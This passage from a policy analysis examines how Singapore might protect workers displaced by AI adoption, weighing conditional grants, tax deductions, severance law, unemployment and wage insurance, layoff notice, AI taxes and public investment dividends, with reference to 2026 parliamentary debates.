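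The firm could also lower its starting payroll before applying. It could buy a cheap AI subscription, dismiss the clerks, wait a year and then apply for a grant for a larger project. Its payroll target would then be $80,000. Basing the target on the highest payroll of the past three years would prevent this, but it would also exclude firms that had shrunk because they lost customers. A business with several companies could transfer staff into the one that holds the grant, which would then appear to be hiring. Officials would have to count the whole group's payroll to stop that.

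A firm can avoid the condition most easily by not applying for the grant. Replacing the five clerks saves twice the value of the grant every year, however the condition is worded.

### Could the government use something other than grants?

Tax deductions would reach more firms, because a profitable company that adopts AI can claim them without a project plan. If a firm could deduct four times the $50,000 it spends on AI, it would save $34,000 at Singapore's company tax rate of 17 per cent, compared with $8,500 from an ordinary deduction. The government could reserve the extra $25,500 for firms that maintain their payroll or keep hiring beginners. That might persuade an undecided firm to fill one junior post, but it would not save five clerks' jobs. A start-up that makes no profit would gain nothing from the deduction, so the condition would not affect it.

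Public contracts can be worth far more to a supplier than a grant. In a November debate about haze, the smoke from regional fires that drifts over Singapore, labour MP Wan Rizal argued that if public contracts protected outdoor workers first, private buyers would follow. Dash agreed in general, according to NTUC's *From haze to job security* (2026). A ministry could similarly require an IT supplier to include beginners on each contract team. Taxpayers would probably pay more for the work, and firms that sell nothing to the state would be unaffected.

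Licence conditions bind firms whether or not they want public money. In *National Day Rally 2026*, Prime Minister Wong (2026) promised that self-driving vehicles would not spread faster than the state could retrain and support affected drivers. The government can keep this promise because it decides where such vehicles may operate. It licenses insurers and banks to keep them solvent and honest, but has no similar control over when they subscribe to AI systems. If it added employment targets to those licences, some of the work could move to Hong Kong or Dubai.

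Controlling access to foreign staff may be the government's strongest way to influence technology and finance companies. When an employer applies to bring in a foreign professional, it already earns points if locals hold enough of its professional jobs. The Economic Strategy Review recommends updating that points system regularly, and the government could add points for hiring local beginners. But this influence weakens as AI improves, because a firm that can replace local analysts with software can replace foreign ones too, and will then care less about losing work passes.

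### Help that does not depend on a subsidy

Other policies protect workers whether or not their employer wants a grant. The table compares them with a grant that carries the new conditions. The starting times are rough estimates.

| Policy | Whom it reaches | How soon it could start | Who pays | If employment falls sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grant with new conditions | Staff and new hires at firms that apply | Within months | Taxpayers, and firms through their promises | Firms with most to gain from job cuts refuse it |
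| Statutory severance pay | Dismissed employees with enough service | One to two years, after a new law | Employers | Pays each person once, if the employer is solvent |
| Unemployment insurance or wider Jobseeker Support | People who lose a job, but not those who never had one | Months to widen the current scheme, longer for insurance | Taxpayers, or workers and employers through contributions | Still pays, but costs soar as contributions fall |
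| Earlier notice of layoffs | People about to lose their jobs | Months by guideline, longer by law | Employers, mostly in lost flexibility | Gives people time but no vacancies |
| Wage insurance | People who move to lower-paid jobs | One to two years | Taxpayers | No help to people who find no job |
| Tax on AI use | Depends on how the state spends the money | Several years | AI companies and their customers | Revenue can grow as AI replaces labour |
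| Public ownership | Every citizen, if the fund pays dividends | Years to build up a large fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Works if the fund owns what becomes profitable |

### Severance pay and unemployment insurance

The opposition Workers' Party brought a motion on the economy to parliament in August 2026. Its leader, Pritam Singh, proposed making retrenchment benefits compulsory, starting from the two weeks' pay per year of service that the tripartite guidelines recommend. He argued that most employers already pay this, so a law would mainly protect the workers who don't receive it and stop irresponsible employers from undercutting the rest (Chin 2026, *Parliament*).

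Mark Lee, a nominated MP, asked whether compulsory benefits would raise costs and change how small businesses hire. Dash replied that the government had considered such a law before and found it inappropriate, but that circumstances had changed. *Unions, employers to be consulted on legislating retrenchment benefits* (Liew, 2026) reports that the government would consult employers and unions before deciding. *Mandating advanced retrenchment notification may push companies to finalise job cuts faster* (Mothership, 2026) reports that Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, had warned in March that forcing large companies in financial trouble to pay benefits could put more jobs at risk. Parliament passed an amended motion, which the Workers' Party opposed.

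Singh's argument is stronger. If about nine in ten eligible workers already get the benefit, a law cannot raise employers' total costs by much, and it could exempt firms close to insolvency, which answers Tan's objection. The nine-in-ten figure covers only firms with ten or more employees, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Compliance with tripartite guidelines for retrenchment benefits* (2026), so workers in the smallest firms may be worse off than it suggests. But the law would change little for most eligible workers, because they already get the benefit. And because the benefit depends on length of service, a graduate dismissed after a year would get two weeks' pay at most.

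Fadli Fawzi, another Workers' Party MP, proposed redundancy insurance that would pay all workers monthly after a retrenchment. Dash answered that this resembled the SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support Scheme, which the government would strengthen instead. The scheme pays up to $6,000 over six months to people who lost their jobs involuntarily, are looking for work and previously earned no more than $5,000 a month. Many of the professionals now losing their jobs earned more than that. Only about 20 per cent of professionals aged 45 to 59 who were retrenched in 2023 and 2024 qualified, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59* (2026). In 2025, fewer than half of retrenched professionals in that age group were back in work within six months.

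The Economic Strategy Review calls for the scheme to cover more professionals. Labour MP Patrick Tay proposed an income limit of $7,600, the median pay of professionals, according to Petir's *Helping PMETs and lower-wage workers alike thrive in a changing world*. Raising the limit alone would not help much, because the payments average $1,000 a month, one seventh of a $7,000 salary. Lau has said support for middle-income professionals would have to improve too.

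Insurance could pay more because workers and employers would contribute. Suppose it replaced 40 per cent of pay for six months. If 8 in every 1,000 workers claimed the full amount each year, contributions of about 0.16 per cent of wages would cover the cost, or $8 a month on a monthly wage of $5,000. If AI displaced 100 in every 1,000, the rate would have to rise to at least 2 per cent. A country could afford that for some time, but payments would stop after six months, when many people would still be looking for work.

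### Would earlier notice help?

In Singapore, firms with ten or more employees must notify the government within five working days after telling workers they will lose their jobs. If a firm tells workers on their last day, official help can arrive only after they have left. In 2025, 77 per cent of notices came at least a week before the last day of work and 73 per cent at least two weeks before, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Oral Answer to PQ on MRN discussions and international comparison* (2026).

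The Economic Strategy Review recommended shortening the deadline and encouraging firms to give advance notice. Tan had argued in March that compulsory advance notice might push companies to decide on job cuts sooner, while managers were still trying to save jobs, and might leak market-sensitive information. The review proposed confidential notice to deal with leaks, but this does not address the concern about earlier decisions. NTUC's leader made the opposite case, that unions could have prevented some retrenchments in 2025 if they had known earlier.

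People Matters reports that about two thirds of workers who got official help before their last day in early 2025 found new jobs within six months, a higher share than is usual for retrenched residents. Early help may explain part of the difference. But employers that give timely notice may also have staff who are easier to place, so the comparison probably overstates the policy's effect.

The manpower ministry is considering notice and severance in its review of the Employment Act. It promised to publish the findings in the second half of 2026, according to the Union of Security Employees, but they had apparently not appeared by early December.

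### Wage insurance

Many displaced workers can find a job, but at lower pay. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference. If a clerk who earned $5,000 a month takes a job at $4,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $500 a month, or $12,000 over two years. The Economic Strategy Review came close to this idea when it asked the government to study ways to smooth income losses for people who change roles.

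The United States ran a wage insurance scheme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to US$10,000 over two years, until it closed to new groups of workers in 2022. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, mainly because they spent less time without a job.

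This evidence is stronger than any available for Singapore's conditional grants, and it directly concerns displaced workers. But wage insurance could encourage people to accept poor jobs, or let employers offer less because the state replaces part of the lost pay. It does nothing for new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure.

### Taxing AI or owning part of it

Economists have mostly studied robot taxes as a way to slow automation or reduce inequality. Some newer proposals are meant to raise money from AI itself. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that governments might take about 3 per cent of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses their models. Some call this a token tax, after tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage.

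Such a tax would hardly slow displacement, because it would add only $600 to a $20,000 subscription that replaces $180,000 of wages. It would also raise little at first. If firms in Singapore spent $1 billion a year on AI (an invented figure), the tax would bring in $30 million, or $200 for each of 150,000 displaced workers. Firms could avoid it by running free models on their own computers. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that if AI displaces labour, governments should first rely more on taxing consumption, which is harder to avoid.

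Public ownership gives citizens a share of the profits instead. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large American companies give 2.5 per cent of their value each year, in shares, to a fund that would pay every adult. Anthropic's 2025 list of policy ideas included national funds with stakes in AI, to be used if disruption is rapid. Both companies would gain if the public accepted fast automation in return for such payments, so the sums should be examined closely. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, which shows that such a scheme can work, but the payment is usually far too small to live on.

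Singapore is better placed than most countries to share the gains from AI with the public because its state already owns large investment funds, whose returns cover about a fifth of government spending. One of them, GIC, has invested in Anthropic. The Economic Strategy Review said the benefits of AI "cannot accrue only to those with capital" and asked for structural changes if disruption became severe, but it did not propose public dividends or specify any other change.

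Paying $1,000 a month to the 900,000 people who lose office jobs in the near-complete scenario would cost $10.8 billion a year. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, it would need $270 billion to cover this. Temasek, another state investor, had a portfolio of $434 billion in 2025, but the government already relies on part of its returns for schools, hospitals and other spending.

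A firm that takes an AI grant could also give its current staff shares in the company, which they would keep if it later dismissed them. A clerk replaced by software would then receive some of the gain from it, and the firm would not have to keep a job it no longer needs. But shares in a small private company are hard to sell, and they may never be worth much if competition forces the firm to pass its savings on to customers.
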